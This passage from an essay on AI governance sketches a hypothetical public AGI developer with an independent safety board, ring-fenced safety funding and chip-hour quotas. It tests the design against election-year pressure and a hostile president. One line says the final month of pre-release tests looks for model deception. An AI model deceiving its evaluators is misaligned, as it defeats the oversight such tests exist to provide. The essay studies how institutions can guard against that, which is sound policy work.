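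People also disagree about how much risk is worth taking. That is partly a question of values, which elected leaders have a better claim to answer. In British monetary policy, the government sets the inflation target and the Bank of England chooses the interest rate. Elected leaders could likewise set the highest acceptable risk for an AGI project, and a safety board could judge whether each model met it. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that American nuclear rules already work this way, with a limit of one large core meltdown per reactor in 10,000 years. Risk estimates for AI would be far less reliable, so a board could present a value judgement as a technical one.

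American law still treats the central bank as special. On the day of the Slaughter ruling, the Supreme Court voted five to four to let Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whom Trump had tried to dismiss, stay in office while her case continued. The Court cited the bank's distinct history. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes the decision as narrow because it rested on the administration's failure to let Cook answer the accusations against her. A new AI safety board would have no comparable history.

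### One possible design

Suppose Congress charters a public AGI developer with a budget of $20 billion a year and gives it these rules (all figures are invented):

1. The safety team gets $600 million a year. Congress appropriates it two years ahead, each year's money lasts for three years, and the Treasury pays it without waiting for a request.
2. At least 15% of the developer's chip-hours go to safety work each quarter, and an outside auditor checks the logs.
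3. An independent safety board sets the tests for each model before training begins. Only the board can waive a test, and it must publish every waiver or, if the details are secret, send them to Congress.
4. The board has five members, no more than three from one party. The developer needs four votes to begin each new stage. If there are fewer than four members, it can keep guarding and monitoring its models but can't begin a new stage.
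5. Congress sets the highest acceptable risk and can overrule the board by passing a law. The president can halt training at any time, but can't restart it without the board.

In a budget freeze, Congress plans to raise the developer's budget to $25 billion but passes a full-year stopgap instead. The safety team still gets its $600 million, because Congress had already appropriated it. The developer can't buy all the chips it wanted, so the safety team's 15% comes from a smaller total, but training slows down too. If Congress then holds the safety budget at $600 million for three years, 3% annual inflation reduces what it can buy by about 8%. A pocket rescission is less of a threat, because the money doesn't expire until its third year. A majority in Congress could still cancel the funding, as one did for public broadcasting.

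Suppose the president promises a new model by 4 July 2028, four months before the election. Training finishes on 1 May, but the required tests take three months. Managers ask the board to drop the last month of tests, which look for deception. Any two members can block the request. If each member independently had a 50% chance of agreeing, the request would pass about 19% of the time, compared with 50% under a simple majority. In practice, the members would face the same pressure and hear the same arguments, so the protection would be weaker.

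If the board refuses, the president must accept an August release or ask Congress to overrule the board. Either choice would be public. Managers could still evade the rules by recording a doubtful result as a pass, as NASA's engineers gradually came to accept damaged seals. The auditor would therefore need the test results as well as the chip logs.

**A hostile new administration.** A president who thinks the tests are a waste of time could take office in January 2029 and dismiss the whole board. The developer couldn't begin its next stage until the Senate had confirmed four new members. The Tennessee Valley Authority's nominees waited about five months for confirmation, so this requirement might give the safety team until the summer. With a friendly Senate, the president could then fill the board with people who would approve almost anything. The limit of three members per party would help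 only a little, because the president could choose a like-minded independent.

The president might also order the developer to ignore the missing board. The CFPB's case suggests that a court could reject such an order within a couple of months, but only if the charter gave someone the right to sue. A training run could finish in that time. The safety team would keep its funding, but new leaders could give it different work.

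The design does not protect the project itself. A president who wanted to end it could halt training on the first day, and the board would have no power to object.
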